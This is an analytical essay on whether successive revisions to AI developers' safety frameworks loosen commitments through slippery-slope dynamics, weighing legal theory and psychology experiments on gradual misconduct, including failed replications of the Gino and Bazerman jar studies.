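# Do Incremental Revisions to AI Lab Safety Policies Follow Slippery-Slope Dynamics?

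## What are AI labs' safety policies, and what would make their revision a slippery slope?

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer states which dangerous abilities it tests its models for, what level of ability calls for extra protection, and what it will do when a model reaches that level. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, proposed the idea in 2023. Its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) dates the first such policy to September 2023. That policy was Anthropic's, and its version history begins on 19 September 2023 (Anthropic, 2026). At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks. Four more joined later, and by December 2025 twelve developers had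 published one.

Developers also revise these documents. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions and found at least two labelled versions for seven of the twelve developers. The slippery-slope worry is that revisions may loosen a framework through small changes that nobody objects to individually, but that people would have opposed if they had come all at once. Testing this requires being clear about what a framework promises and what "slippery slope" means.

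### What a framework contains

Most frameworks work as a chain of if-then rules. OpenAI's rule on biological and chemical weapons, which METR reproduces, for example, begins with a capability threshold, the level of a dangerous ability at which the developer must act. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Evaluations then test whether a model has reached the threshold. If it has, OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it deploys the model. The safeguards are security that keeps outsiders from stealing the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and protections against misuse, such as filters on what users ask and what the model answers. A higher threshold, "Critical", requires safeguards while the model is still in development.

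Some frameworks require the developer to stop if the safeguards are not ready. This pause commitment was central to the early policies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the 2023 original as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable.

By METR's count, nine of the twelve frameworks have capability thresholds, nine have conditions for halting deployment, and eight have conditions for halting development. All twelve have provisions for updating the framework.

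The developer writes the framework, runs or commissions the tests, decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, and amends the text. Even where the law now requires a framework, as in California, the developer still writes it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. One reason for the low scores was vague wording. Most developers use phrases like "may consider" even for decisions as serious as a pause, and leave it unclear who makes the final decision.

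A usage policy sets out what customers may and may not do with a model, and might, for instance, ban using it to plan an attack. The developer enforces these rules on its customers, whereas a framework binds the developer itself. A developer that weakens its framework is therefore promising less, while one that weakens its usage policy is allowing its customers more and may gain customers as a result.

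### How a commitment weakens without disappearing

Suppose a framework says, "We will have outside experts test every new model for biological-weapons ability before release." The next version changes "will have" to "aim to have", and the version after that changes it to "may have". All three versions mention the experts, the test and the deadline, so a reader who checks only whether the framework covers outside testing would see no difference. Under the first wording, a release without an outside test breaks the commitment. Under the second, the developer only has to have tried, which is hard for outsiders to check, and under the third, no release could break the commitment.

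Zhu counts as a commitment any statement that binds the developer to a practice, at whatever strength, and ranks the strengths on a scale:

1. "must", "will", "commit to", and plain present-tense statements of practice ("we test every model");
2. "intend to", "aim to", "expect to";
3. "may", "could", "consider";
4. "recommend", "encourage".

A move down the scale weakens a commitment even if the rest of the sentence stays the same. Zhu cites a framework that originally stated that the safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) "will be updated through red-teaming" (deliberate attempts to break the system's protections). The later version stated that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary".

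A revision could also weaken the invented sentence while keeping "will", by changing "every new model" to "every major new model" or "outside experts" to "experts". Zhu therefore treats a change as material when it alters any of six things: the commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, the responsible actor, the strength of the obligation, what the developer discloses, or what follows from a result. Most of the material changes in Zhu's collection involve something other than the verb.

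### The slope as an argument and the slope as a process

People usually encounter the slippery slope as an argument. Anderson, Ruisch and Pizarro (2023), in *On the Highway to Hell*, give its general form: if the fairly harmless action A happens, the worse outcome B will follow, so we should not do A. The argument gives a reason to refuse a first step that might be acceptable on its own, and it can persuade people whether or not B would follow. Anderson and colleagues found that people expect someone who has committed one immoral act to commit more of them later, but they make no claim about whether such expectations are accurate. *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, a law article, likewise distinguishes slippery-slope arguments from slippery-slope events and holds that a theory has to connect the two.

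The legal scholar Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, treats a slippery slope as a causal process in which decision A materially raises the probability that others will bring about decision B. A does not have to logically imply B, and a slope can exist even if people could draw a clear line between the two, because they may not actually draw it. Volokh also explains why one might doubt that slopes exist. If voters were fully rational, had unlimited time and had simple, stable preferences, a B that was unpopular today would be just as unpopular after A. So anyone who claims that a slope is real needs to explain what A changes.

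This sets a fairly high bar for AI policies. An earlier loosening must have made a later one more likely, or easier to get away with. The fact that a framework is weaker in version 3 than in version 1 is not, by itself, evidence of a slippery slope.

### Three ways a revision could slide

Volokh's definition of a slippery slope covers both sudden and gradual slides, but the worry about safety frameworks concerns only slides that happen in small steps. Three processes could produce a slide of this kind.

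**Observers overlook small steps.** In *Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes*, a reposted part of the 2003 article, Volokh notes that people have little time for policy questions and prefer to spend it on big ones. They dismiss a minor change or defer to whatever institution they normally trust. Similarly, a reporter who covered the first step may have no interest in the sixth. None of this requires anyone to change their opinion, and a reader who ignored each revision might still object to the combined change if somebody laid it out.

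Volokh also describes the opposite case, in which people who oppose every tax rise on principle may be harder to beat in ten fights over two percentage points each than in one fight over twenty. Some people do watch safety frameworks closely. For example, a nonprofit called The Midas Project logs edits to AI companies' policies. The claim that small revisions go unnoticed therefore needs evidence.

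**People who take one step find the next easier.** The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* reports experiments by Welsh and colleagues under the headline that minor misdeeds lead to major ones. The usual explanation is that a small breach dulls the conscience or provides an excuse that can also justify a larger one. A company has no conscience, so the process would have to work through the staff who loosen its policies. They would have a precedent to cite and would have seen that nothing bad came of it.

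This kind of slope can also arise without a psychological cause. In Volokh's example, gun registration makes later confiscation easier because the government then knows which houses to search. Similarly, a developer that stopped paying outside testers would find it easy to drop its promise to publish their findings. A policy's version history would probably look much the same whether or not the cause was psychological.

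**Each new version of a policy becomes the standard for judging the next.** In *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, Gino and Bazerman (2009) use Tenbrunsel and Messick's idea of an "induction mechanism". People use past actions as the benchmark for new ones, so anything close to what they accepted last time seems acceptable now. Gino and Bazerman give the example of an auditor whose client stretches the accounting rules slightly further each year and by the fourth year is breaking the law in places. They expect this auditor to approve the fourth year's accounts more readily than one who saw the same violations after three clean years.

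In *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes*, Volokh describes an "is-ought heuristic", by which people take the existence of a legal rule as evidence that the rule is right. When Congress debated internet tracking in 2001, both sides argued over how closely it resembled logging dialled telephone numbers, which the Supreme Court had already allowed. Hardly anyone asked whether the Court had been right to allow it. Volokh conjectures that this happens most where the subject is complex, few people hold firm views, and the public trusts the institution that made the rule. Capability thresholds for AI are certainly complex, but it is much less clear whether the public trusts AI developers in the way it trusts courts.

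Showing a reader the first version beside the latest can help distinguish this process from inattention. A reader who simply missed the intermediate changes should then object, but one whose standard has shifted with the text may not.

### What a version history should show

A developer may loosen its safety framework for reasons unrelated to a slippery slope. It may learn that a rule was badly made, its competitors may have fewer scruples or be moving faster, or its leaders may change their minds and say so. Each explanation should leave somewhat different evidence.

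| Explanation | Pattern of changes | Reasons and reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Observers overlook small steps | Many small changes, mostly loosening | Little objection to small changes, much more to a large one |
| One step makes the next easier | Loosening that grows from one revision to the next | Earlier excuses return to cover larger changes |
| The latest version becomes the standard | Small changes in one direction, with no return to older wording | Developer and critics compare the new text only with the one before it |
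| Learning | Changes in both directions | Reasons that point to a particular experience or finding |
| Competition | Loosening that follows rivals' moves | Reasons or clauses that refer to rivals |
| Deliberate reversal | One large change | An open announcement and an immediate argument about it |

A single edit can fit several rows because the traces overlap. In its first year under the policy, Anthropic finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. The next version extended the interval to six months, which Anthropic said would avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. This could be read as learning, since Anthropic gave a specific reason, or as a company doubling a deadline it had missed. The edit alone isn't enough to tell which reading is right, so it helps to know what else changed at the time and whether any later changes made the policy stricter.

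Competition is the hardest alternative explanation to separate from a slippery slope, because steady pressure from other companies would also produce a series of small loosenings in one direction. The timing of revisions and what developers say about their rivals should distinguish the two. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky points out that Anthropic's policy always included a warning that the company might revise away key commitments if other developers did not hold to similar ones. Version 3.4 of the policy, from July 2026, has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Stelling and colleagues note that several developers now measure the risk of their own models against that of competitors' models, which could let standards fall across the industry. That would also be a slippery slope, but across companies, so the history of any one framework would show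 only part of it.

Deliberate reversal is easier to recognise. Anthropic called version 3.0 of its policy (February 2026) a comprehensive rewrite and published its reasons. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replied that the company had abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Such a large, open and publicly criticised change is nearly the opposite of a step that nobody notices. It could still be the end of a slippery slope if smaller changes led to it, but that would need separate evidence.

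### Loosening a policy is not cheating

The psychological experiments concern wrongdoing. Gino and Bazerman define unethical behaviour as action that is "either illegal or morally unacceptable to the larger community", and their participants decided whether to approve inflated estimates that earned them money. Loosening a safety policy is not in itself unethical, because the old rule may have been too strict, aimed at the wrong danger, or harmful. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic defended the rewrite partly by arguing that the consequences of reaching the old policy's higher thresholds were so burdensome that the company had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached them. If that is correct, a looser rule could give outsiders a more accurate picture of the risk.

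Applying findings about cheating to policy revisions therefore requires further argument. One would have to show that a given revision breached a standard that exists apart from the current text, such as a promise employees or regulators had relied on, and that people who ought to have objected failed to do so because the step was small. The situations are similar in that developers gain from looser rules, much as the participants gained from inflated estimates, and outside readers have limited attention. But the participants judged one case after another in a single sitting, while anyone with both versions of a framework can compare them side by side for as long as they like.

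Volokh's mechanisms are easier to apply to other settings, because a voter who ignores a small change in the law is not cheating anyone. But he supports them with hypotheticals based on American political controversies and did not test them experimentally.

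## Do observers overlook misconduct more when it grows in small steps?

The usual evidence for this claim is the 2009 paper by Gino and Bazerman that gave the example of the auditor. In four laboratory studies, they found that people approved false figures far more often when the figures had moved away from the truth gradually than when they had done so all at once. A direct replication later failed to confirm the result, and Bazerman, who took part in it, no longer stands by the paper. Even if the results were sound, they would fit the worry about safety policies less well than their summary suggests.

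### The jar studies

In the first study, 76 people, most of them students, looked at photographs of a jar of pennies on a computer screen. They first saw three practice jars with the true amounts, because people tend to guess too low, and then guessed the amounts in 16 jars. Next, they acted as approvers for 16 rounds. In each round, they saw a photograph with an estimate below it and either rejected the estimate or signed a statement that they honestly believed it was accurate to within 10%.

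The jar always held about $10. For half of the participants, the estimate was also about $10 for ten rounds, then jumped to about $14 in round 11 and stayed there. For the other half, it climbed by roughly 40 cents a round, from $10.01 in round 1 to $13.59 in round 10 and about $14 in round 11. By round 4, it was already 12% above the true amount. From round 11 on, both groups saw the same inflated estimates, so a difference in what they approved should come from the estimates they had seen earlier.

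The pay gave approvers a reason to overlook false estimates, much as fees do for auditors. They earned 4% of every estimate they accepted and nothing for a rejection. The computer had a 10% chance of checking each estimate, and approvers lost $5 if it checked one they had accepted that was more than 10% off. Accepting a $14 estimate that was this far off therefore earned 56 cents, against an expected penalty of 50 cents. An approver who cared only about average earnings would have accepted every estimate, in either group, even knowing it was false.

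In rounds 11 to 16, the gradual group approved 52% of the inflated estimates and the abrupt group 24%. To check that people saw inflated estimates as unethical, Gino and Bazerman asked 36 other people to rate them. The less accurate these raters thought an estimate was, the less ethical they considered it.

The later studies kept the same sequence of estimates but changed the task or the pay. The approval rates below cover rounds 11 to 16, except those for Study 2, which cover rounds 11 and 12.

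| Study | People | What approvers earned money for | Approval, gradual group | Approval, abrupt group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76 | Approving | 52% | 24% |
| 2 | 74 | Approving | 43% | 12% |
| 3, variable pay | 73 | Approving | 56% | 32% |
| 3, fixed pay | 75 | Taking part | 31% | 16% |
| 4 | 65 | Judging correctly | 19% | 3% |

### Did participants miss the inflation or go along with it?

A participant who approved a false estimate might have overlooked the inflation, but they might also have come to believe that the jar held more than it did, or noticed the inflation and approved the estimate for the money. Studies 2 to 4 tried to distinguish these explanations.

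In Study 2, participants stopped approving estimates after round 12 and guessed the next four jars themselves, earning 8% of each guess that came within 10% of the truth. The gradual group guessed $11.14 on average and the abrupt group $10.23. Gino and Bazerman interpreted this as a sign that the gradual increase had changed what people believed about the jar, but noted that participants had not come to fully believe the estimates they approved.

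The change in belief was much too small to explain the approvals. A $14 estimate is accurate to within 10% only if the jar holds at least $12.73, and judging by the spread of the guesses, few participants thought it did. But 59% of the gradual group had approved the $14 estimate in round 12, so most of them had probably signed a statement they did not believe or had not thought about. The pay also rewarded guessing slightly high, since a guess of $11 earned more than the true $10 and was still within the margin.

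In Study 3, about half of the 148 participants received a fixed sum whatever they approved, so they had no financial incentive to approve. Without that incentive, approval fell by almost half for both gradual and abrupt inflation, and the gap between the two remained. Across the study, the financial incentive raised approval about as much as gradual inflation did.

In the same study, Gino and Bazerman looked for signs that the gradual group was unaware of the problem. Participants completed 12 word fragments, such as one beginning with "fr" that could become "fraud" or "fruit". The abrupt group averaged 1.34 words related to unethical behaviour, and the gradual group 0.96. The gradual group also decided faster, taking 5.6 seconds per estimate against 7.4. Both results fit the idea that a gradual increase does not bring cheating to mind, but they are indirect. A sudden jump of $4 might make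 people pause and think of cheating whether or not the gradual group had noticed anything. Gino and Bazerman left open whether participants failed to see the change, or saw it but did not think of it as wrong.

Study 4 is the cleanest test of overlooking because participants no longer profited from approving inflated estimates. They earned $1 each time they correctly judged whether an estimate was within 10% of the truth, so anyone who approved a $14 estimate lost money. Their approvals therefore look like real mistakes. The gradual group made these mistakes 19% of the time and the abrupt group 3%. This suggests that a slow climb makes inflation harder to catch, but even the gradual group rejected about four out of five inflated estimates when they had a reason to catch them. A nonprofit that logs edits to AI policies has a similar incentive to notice problems, while the approvers in Study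 1 are more like an auditor who depends on the client's fees.

### Participants got used to the jump as well

The round-by-round figures from Study 1 show something that the averages hide:

| Approval in round | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual group | 26% | 61% | 53% | 61% | 50% | 61% |
| Abrupt group | 3% | 24% | 29% | 32% | 21% | 37% |

Almost everyone in the abrupt group rejected the first $14 estimate, but five rounds later more than a third of them approved one just like it. Gino and Bazerman suggested that people may adapt to unethical behaviour they rejected at first, or that participants began to doubt their own judgement as they kept seeing the same high figure.

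The gradual group's figures make this harder to interpret. Its approval rate more than doubled between rounds 11 and 12, although the estimates barely moved, going from $13.59 in round 10 to $14.02 in round 11 and $14.01 in round 12. Approval in this group was also lowest in round 11 in each of the other three studies. The jar may have looked emptier in that round's photograph, which could also explain part of the abrupt group's early rise. Or the gradual group may have relaxed once the estimates stopped climbing. The paper's tables begin at round 11, so they don't show whether approval in this group had been falling until then.

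If the adaptation is real, a developer could also get people to accept a lower standard by making one large, unpopular change to its safety framework and waiting for readers to get used to it. A lack of protest a year later would then be weak evidence that the change had been gradual. Study 4 suggests a limit to this adaptation. Participants there earned money for accuracy, and the abrupt group's approval rose only from 0% to 6% over the same six rounds.

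### The failed replication

Bazerman withdrew his support for the paper in a statement dated 25 February 2025 on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's co-authors report what they know about the data behind their joint papers. He wrote that he had taken part in repeating "a representative study" from the paper, with the original procedure and new participants. The repeat did not confirm the original results, he wrote, and he had "lost faith in the paper's claims" as a result. FORRT's register of replications, in its list for the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*, has one attempt to replicate the 2009 paper, presumably the same one, and records it as a failure.

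Bazerman's statement omits which of the four studies the team repeated, how many people took part, and how large a difference they found, all of which affect how much weight the failed replication deserves. In Study 1, the gap between the groups was about 0.86 standard deviations, which is large for this kind of experiment. A repeat of that study with 76 people would have had roughly a 96% chance of detecting a gap that large, but less than a 50% chance of detecting one half the size. So unless the replication was very small, it is strong evidence against an effect as large as the one Gino and Bazerman reported, though it could be compatible with a much weaker one.

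Failed replications are common. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (*Nature*, 2026) tested 274 claims from 164 papers. Its replications had a very good chance of detecting the original effects, but only 55% of the claims and 49% of the papers replicated. A failed replication is therefore not, by itself, evidence that anyone mishandled the original data.

The original data are unlikely to settle the matter, because Gino's only co-author, Bazerman, cannot check the numbers. He reported on the Many Co-Authors website that he never had the raw data and does not have what he would need to reproduce the published results. He also reported that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies. That is unremarkable for a first author, since the website counts even managing a research assistant as involvement.

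Two other papers that Bazerman wrote with Gino have fared similarly. One, from 2010, found that people judge a decision's ethics partly by how it turns out, especially when they know who the victim is. *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* (Li, Moore and colleagues, 2025) repeated one of its studies with Bazerman on the team, and the main preregistered analysis did not reproduce the result. Bazerman disowned the 2010 paper on Many Co-Authors on the same day as the 2009 one. In May 2025 he added a similar statement about a 2011 paper on cheating and "motivated forgetting", after another failed replication. These failures involved different experiments and do not directly count against the jar studies, but they make it harder to trust a result from the same collaboration that nobody has reproduced.

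### Harvard's case against Gino

Separately from the replications, Gino is also at the centre of a dispute about fabricated data. *Data Falsificada (Part 1)* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2023), the first of four posts on the blog Data Colada, reported evidence of fraud in four papers she co-authored. The bloggers had taken their concerns to Harvard Business School, where she was a professor, in autumn 2021. According to *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties* (Carapezza, 2025), an internal investigation found that her research relied on falsified data, and the university revoked her tenure in May 2025. Gino denies misconduct and sued Harvard in 2023.

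On 2 November 2026, a federal judge ruled for Harvard on all eight of Francesca Gino's claims without a trial. He considered how Harvard had treated her and stressed that he was not deciding whether she had committed research misconduct (Chavez, 2026, *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino's Claims, Averting Trial*). He wrote that no reasonable jury could conclude from the evidence that Harvard had revoked her tenure dishonestly or without a reasonable basis (quoted in Flaherty, 2026, *Judge Sides With Harvard in Gino's Tenure Case*).

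Later in November, Gino asked the judge to reconsider her claim for breach of contract, and Harvard's defamation claim against her is still pending, according to Chavez and Devine Guzmán (2026), *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*. They date the papers in dispute to 2012, 2014, 2015 and 2020. Bazerman co-authored the 2012 paper, Shu, Mazar and colleagues (2012), *Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient and decreases dishonest self-reports*, which also failed to replicate and which the journal has retracted. *Data Falsificada (Part 4)*, by Uri, Joe and Leif (2023), examines the 2020 paper, which is about the moral side of professional networking.

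The 2009 jar paper is not among the four, and neither Harvard's reported findings nor the judge's ruling covers it. The case against relying on it is that the replication failed and Bazerman cannot check the data.

### Evidence that does not depend on Gino

The idea behind the jar studies came partly from vision research. Gino and Bazerman cite Simons's (2000) finding that people often miss gradual changes in front of them. This supports a modest version of the claim that small steps escape notice. But someone watching a picture change can compare it only with their memory of how it looked before, and seeing a change is a different task from judging whether it is acceptable. Gino and Bazerman offered the comparison as an analogy and said that the processes in ethical judgement might not be perceptual.

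In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari and colleagues (2018) studied how people's standards change. Participants judged long series of items, deciding for example whether a dot was blue or whether a proposed study was unethical. When the experimenters made blue dots rarer, participants began to call purple dots blue. They also began to see neutral faces as threatening when threatening faces became rare, and innocuous requests as unethical when unethical ones became rare. This happened even when the experimenters warned participants about the effect, or told them to resist it and paid them for doing so.

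This is probably the best support for the idea that each new version of a policy becomes the standard for judging the next. Participants seem to have judged each item against the ones they had seen recently, even when they tried to hold their standard steady. However, their standards became stricter. To apply the result to loosening, we have to assume that the process also works in reverse, so that people who see more and more violations count fewer things as violations. Levari and colleagues also varied how often violations appeared, whereas a slippery slope involves violations that become more serious. Their result could even predict the opposite of a slippery slope. If drastic changes to safety frameworks are rare, people who monitor the frameworks may start to object to trivial rewording.

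People may also judge misconduct less harshly when it is familiar. A wrongdoing seems less unethical to people who have come across it before, which psychologists call the "moral repetition effect". A preregistered online experiment with about 1,000 participants found the effect again. It doesn't require small steps, because it occurs when people encounter the same wrongdoing repeatedly. It resembles what happened to the abrupt group in the jar studies, who saw the same inflated figure round after round.

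On the other hand, a first offence might make observers watch the next step more closely if they expect one immoral act to lead to more, as people did in the work by Anderson and colleagues. This would help only if the observers noticed the first step and thought it was wrong. The finding is also about judgements of individual people, and readers may not think about a company's document in the same way.

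All these findings concern people judging others' conduct. Wrongdoers may behave differently, and in *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* severe bribery was more likely when the opportunity came abruptly.

### What can still be said about observers

Little evidence now supports the claim that observers accept the same misconduct more readily if it has grown gradually. One paper reported this effect directly, but a replication did not confirm it, and one of the paper's two authors has abandoned the claim. It could still be true in a weaker form, but the jar studies are not good evidence that the public will let a developer loosen its policy as long as it does so slowly.

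A safer conclusion is that people judge new cases partly by comparison with what they have recently seen, and that they can miss slow changes when they have to rely on memory. So someone who reads each version of a safety framework as it comes out could plausibly miss how much the text has changed over time. How often this happens, and whether it affects what developers get away with, are open questions.

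An experiment could test this with actual policies. One group would read every version of a framework in order and say after each whether the changes were acceptable. A second group would read only the first and last versions. If the first group accepted the last version more readily, the experimenters could show its members a marked-up copy of every difference between the first and last versions, to find out whether they had missed the changes or their standard had shifted. The experiment should also include a group that reads the last version several times, because the jar studies suggest that people may get used to a new standard whether it arrives gradually or all at once.

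Without an experiment like this, anyone who argues that observers overlook the loosening of AI safety policies has to rely on evidence from past revisions about who read the new versions, how soon they noticed the changes, and whether they objected.

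## Do small breaches make larger ones by the same people more likely?

Experiments on people's own cheating have had conflicting results. In one, students cheated most when the reward for cheating rose gradually, and in another, people's lies grew even though the stakes stayed the same. But in a series of bribery experiments, people were more likely to pay a large bribe when they had no earlier chance to pay a small one, and several later studies found no steady rise in lying over time. The best-known example from an organisation, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, does look like a slippery slope, but it seems to have happened through the way engineers reasoned about risk rather than because they felt less guilt about doing wrong.

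### When the reward for cheating rises gradually

Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues (2015), in *The Slippery Slope*, ran four experiments in which the temptation to cheat changed over several rounds. The Association for Psychological Science describes the first of them. Seventy-three students solved maths problems in three rounds, checked their own answers, and paid themselves from an envelope of cash. They did not know that code numbers on their papers would let the experimenters compare what they had solved with what they had taken. The groups differed only in the pay for each correct answer:

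| Group | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | $0.25 | $1.00 | $2.50 |
| Abrupt | nothing | nothing | $2.50 |
| Level | $2.50 | $2.50 | $2.50 |

The gradual group cheated at twice the rate of the others, although all three groups could take the same amount in round 3. The level group could steal $2.50 an answer from the start, so its students had plenty of opportunity to get used to cheating by round 3. Practice at cheating therefore can't explain the result, and something about the rising reward must have mattered. Belot and van de Ven (2019) point out in *Is Dishonesty Persistent?* that the abrupt group cheated no less than the level group, so two rounds without temptation did not leave students any more honest.

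Welsh and colleagues attribute the effect to moral disengagement, the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for the ways people avoid blaming themselves for acts they would normally condemn. People can easily justify a small breach, and they can then use the same justification for a slightly larger one. UNC Kenan-Flagler, the business school of one of the four researchers, gives "No one got hurt" and "Everyone does it" as typical excuses.

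Two of the later experiments tested this explanation. *Dishonest behavior can transition to continuous ethical transgressions* (Reeck and Ariely, 2025) describes them and reanalyses the data. Participants saw dots flash on a screen and said which side had more, but one answer paid better than the other whether or not it was true. Over 50 rounds, one group got more and more chances to profit from a wrong answer, while the other got them only in the last five rounds. Just before those five rounds, everyone rated excuses for wrong answers, such as that picking the wrong side was acceptable "as long as you tried". The first group accepted more of these excuses, and people who accepted more of them went on to cheat more.

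Reeck and Ariely counted the participants who took the profitable wrong answer every time at the end. In the smaller experiment, with 92 people, 26.1% of the gradual group and 6.5% of the abrupt group did so, which is 12 people and three if the groups were equal in size. They also found that excuses accounted for part of the difference, but the estimate is very imprecise (0.47, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 1.22). Everyone they counted had started an unbroken run of higher-paying answers before the questionnaire, so some people may have cheated first and found the excuse afterwards.

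Welsh and colleagues also found a way to weaken the effect. They had some participants complete words such as "vigilance" and "secure", write down an outcome they strongly wanted to avoid, and describe how they would avoid it. This "prevention focus" reduced cheating in the final rounds. The idea came partly from earlier work by Gino and Margolis, but the result does not depend on Gino's data. The exercise was short and came just before the temptation, so it does not show that a company's general talk of caution would have the same effect over several years.

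### When the stakes stay the same

Neil Garrett and colleagues (2016) asked whether lies grow through repetition alone. Their participants looked at photographs of jars holding between £15 and £35 in pennies and advised a partner, who was secretly working with the experimenters, on how much each jar held. In one block of 60 photographs, exaggerating benefited the participant at the partner's expense. In another it benefited both, and in a third it benefited the partner but cost the participant money. In a baseline block, accurate advice was best for everyone. The experimenters took a participant's baseline answers as their real beliefs about the jars, and measured each lie by how far the advice differed from those answers.

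Among 55 participants, lies grew over a block of trials if they benefited the liar, but not if they cost the liar money. When the lie cost the partner money, the growth was statistically clear and medium-sized, at about 0.46 standard deviations. A second experiment, with 25 people, compared lies that helped only the participant with lies that helped only the partner. Both started at a similar level, but only the self-serving lies grew. Boredom or a general drift towards higher numbers is therefore an unlikely explanation, since either should have affected both kinds of lie.

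Twenty-five people from the first experiment did the task in a brain scanner. Garrett and colleagues looked at regions that earlier research had linked to emotion, chiefly the amygdala. The amygdala's response to a lie of a given size was weaker late in the block than early on. When this response dropped sharply from one lie to the next, the lie after that tended to be larger. Average activity in the amygdala did not simply fall over time, though the study is often said to have found that its response to lying fades.

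In a commentary on the study, Engelmann and Fehr (2016) pointed out that the experimenters had varied the payouts at random, so participants getting used to the money could not explain the result. But both brain findings are based on 25 people, and the statistical evidence for them is only moderately strong (p = 0.027 and p = 0.021). The amygdala responds to many things besides guilt, so the scans do not directly show that participants felt less bad about lying.

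The experiment also had no comparison group that saw the later photographs without first seeing the earlier ones. So it shows that self-serving lies grew, but not that the early lies caused the later ones. Participants may have become bolder because nobody challenged them. That could still be a slippery slope on Volokh's definition, but the brain's adaptation to lying would explain little of it.

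Ariely co-wrote the 2016 study, the 2025 reanalysis and the retracted 2012 paper on signing forms. According to the 2016 paper's list of contributions, he helped design that study but did not collect or analyse the data.

### Why did bribery go the other way?

Köbis and colleagues (2017) tested whether bribery follows a slippery slope. Participants played the head of a company competing for business and could bribe a public official. According to Scientific American's *Leaping into Corruption*, the large bribe bought the official's favour in every later tie. One group could offer a small bribe first and the large one afterwards, while the other went straight to the large bribe. Jacobs reports in *We Don’t Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior* that the first experiment had 86 students. The small bribe was an invitation to a banquet and the large one was a holiday.

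Across four experiments by Köbis and colleagues, more people tried the large bribe when it came without the small one. Neither the payoffs, which were kept the same, nor participants' opinions of the acts explained the difference. Köbis suggested that people may dislike being corrupt repeatedly and prefer to "reap the benefits of larger forms of corruption in a single act", especially if the decisions come in quick succession, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *When a “Golden Opportunity” to Bribe Arises, It’s Hard to Pass Up*.

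The tasks differ in ways that could account for the opposite results. Welsh's students overstated their score in every round and only the reward changed, so they never had to decide whether to move on to a worse kind of act. In the bribery game the act itself became worse, and the gradual route required two separate decisions to bribe someone, which gave participants two occasions to think about what they were doing. Participants in Welsh's and Garrett's experiments could also cheat by a small amount, such as claiming one extra answer or overstating a jar's value by a pound, and still feel fairly honest, which is much harder to do with a bribe.

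A safety framework can be loosened in both ways. Changing "every new model" to "every major new model" is more like claiming an extra answer, because the drafters can tell themselves that the rule is still there. Deleting a pause commitment is more like the holiday. If each loosening draws new criticism, a company might also prefer to make all the changes in one rewrite, for the reason Köbis gives.

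### Do the results hold up?

Neither the reanalysis of Welsh's data nor the favourable commentary on Garrett's study is a replication. The studies below test the general idea with other tasks, and none repeats Welsh's three-round design exactly.

The largest body of evidence comes from experiments in which people privately observe something random, such as a die roll, and are paid according to what they report. Belot and van de Ven cite Abeler and colleagues' review of 90 such studies. In those with repeated decisions, people showed no clear tendency to become more or less truthful over time. This counts against the idea that lying generally leads to more lying. It is weaker evidence against Welsh's result, which concerns the effect of rising pay, because pay in these studies stayed constant.

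Belot and van de Ven changed the stakes partway through a game in which sellers knew whether a product was good or bad, and earned more if they convinced a buyer that it was good. With high stakes, a successful lie raised the seller's pay from nothing to €30, and with low stakes, from €12 to €18. In the first experiment, with 138 students, sellers who started with high stakes lied 87% of the time when they had a bad product, but only 27% of the time after the stakes fell. They then lied less than sellers who had only faced low stakes, though they should have lied more if a habit of dishonesty had carried over.

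The sellers who started with low stakes are closer to the slippery-slope case. They lied 48% of the time at first and 54% after the stakes rose, well below the 87% among those who faced high stakes from the start. So starting small did not lead to more lying later. Some of this gap may reflect a general decline in lying, which a second experiment found in sellers whose stakes never changed. Belot and van de Ven also raised the stakes in one jump, so they did not test the gradual increase that mattered in Welsh's study.

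*Cognitive load promotes honesty* (Reis, Pfister and Foerster, 2022) came closer to testing Garrett's finding. Participants reported die rolls for money while memorising strings of letters. Honest reports would average 3.5. In the first experiment, with 40 people, the average report fell from 3.82 in the first half to 3.70 in the second, just short of statistical significance. Reis and colleagues wondered whether the payment method explained the difference from Garrett, who had paid participants for one randomly chosen trial, since people who can watch their earnings accumulate might lose interest in lying for more. A second, preregistered experiment with 46 people compared the two payment methods, and lying did not rise significantly under either. However, the exaggerations were small throughout, so a slight increase would have been hard to detect.

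Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Less Unethical Behavior Happen?*, tested the same explanation and reached the opposite conclusion. They had 76 students roll a virtual die for 20 rounds. Lying increased over the rounds when students were paid for one random round, but rose and then fell when they were paid for every round. This difference would reconcile Garrett's result with an earlier experiment by Effron and colleagues, who paid for every round and found no escalation until people knew it was their last chance to cheat.

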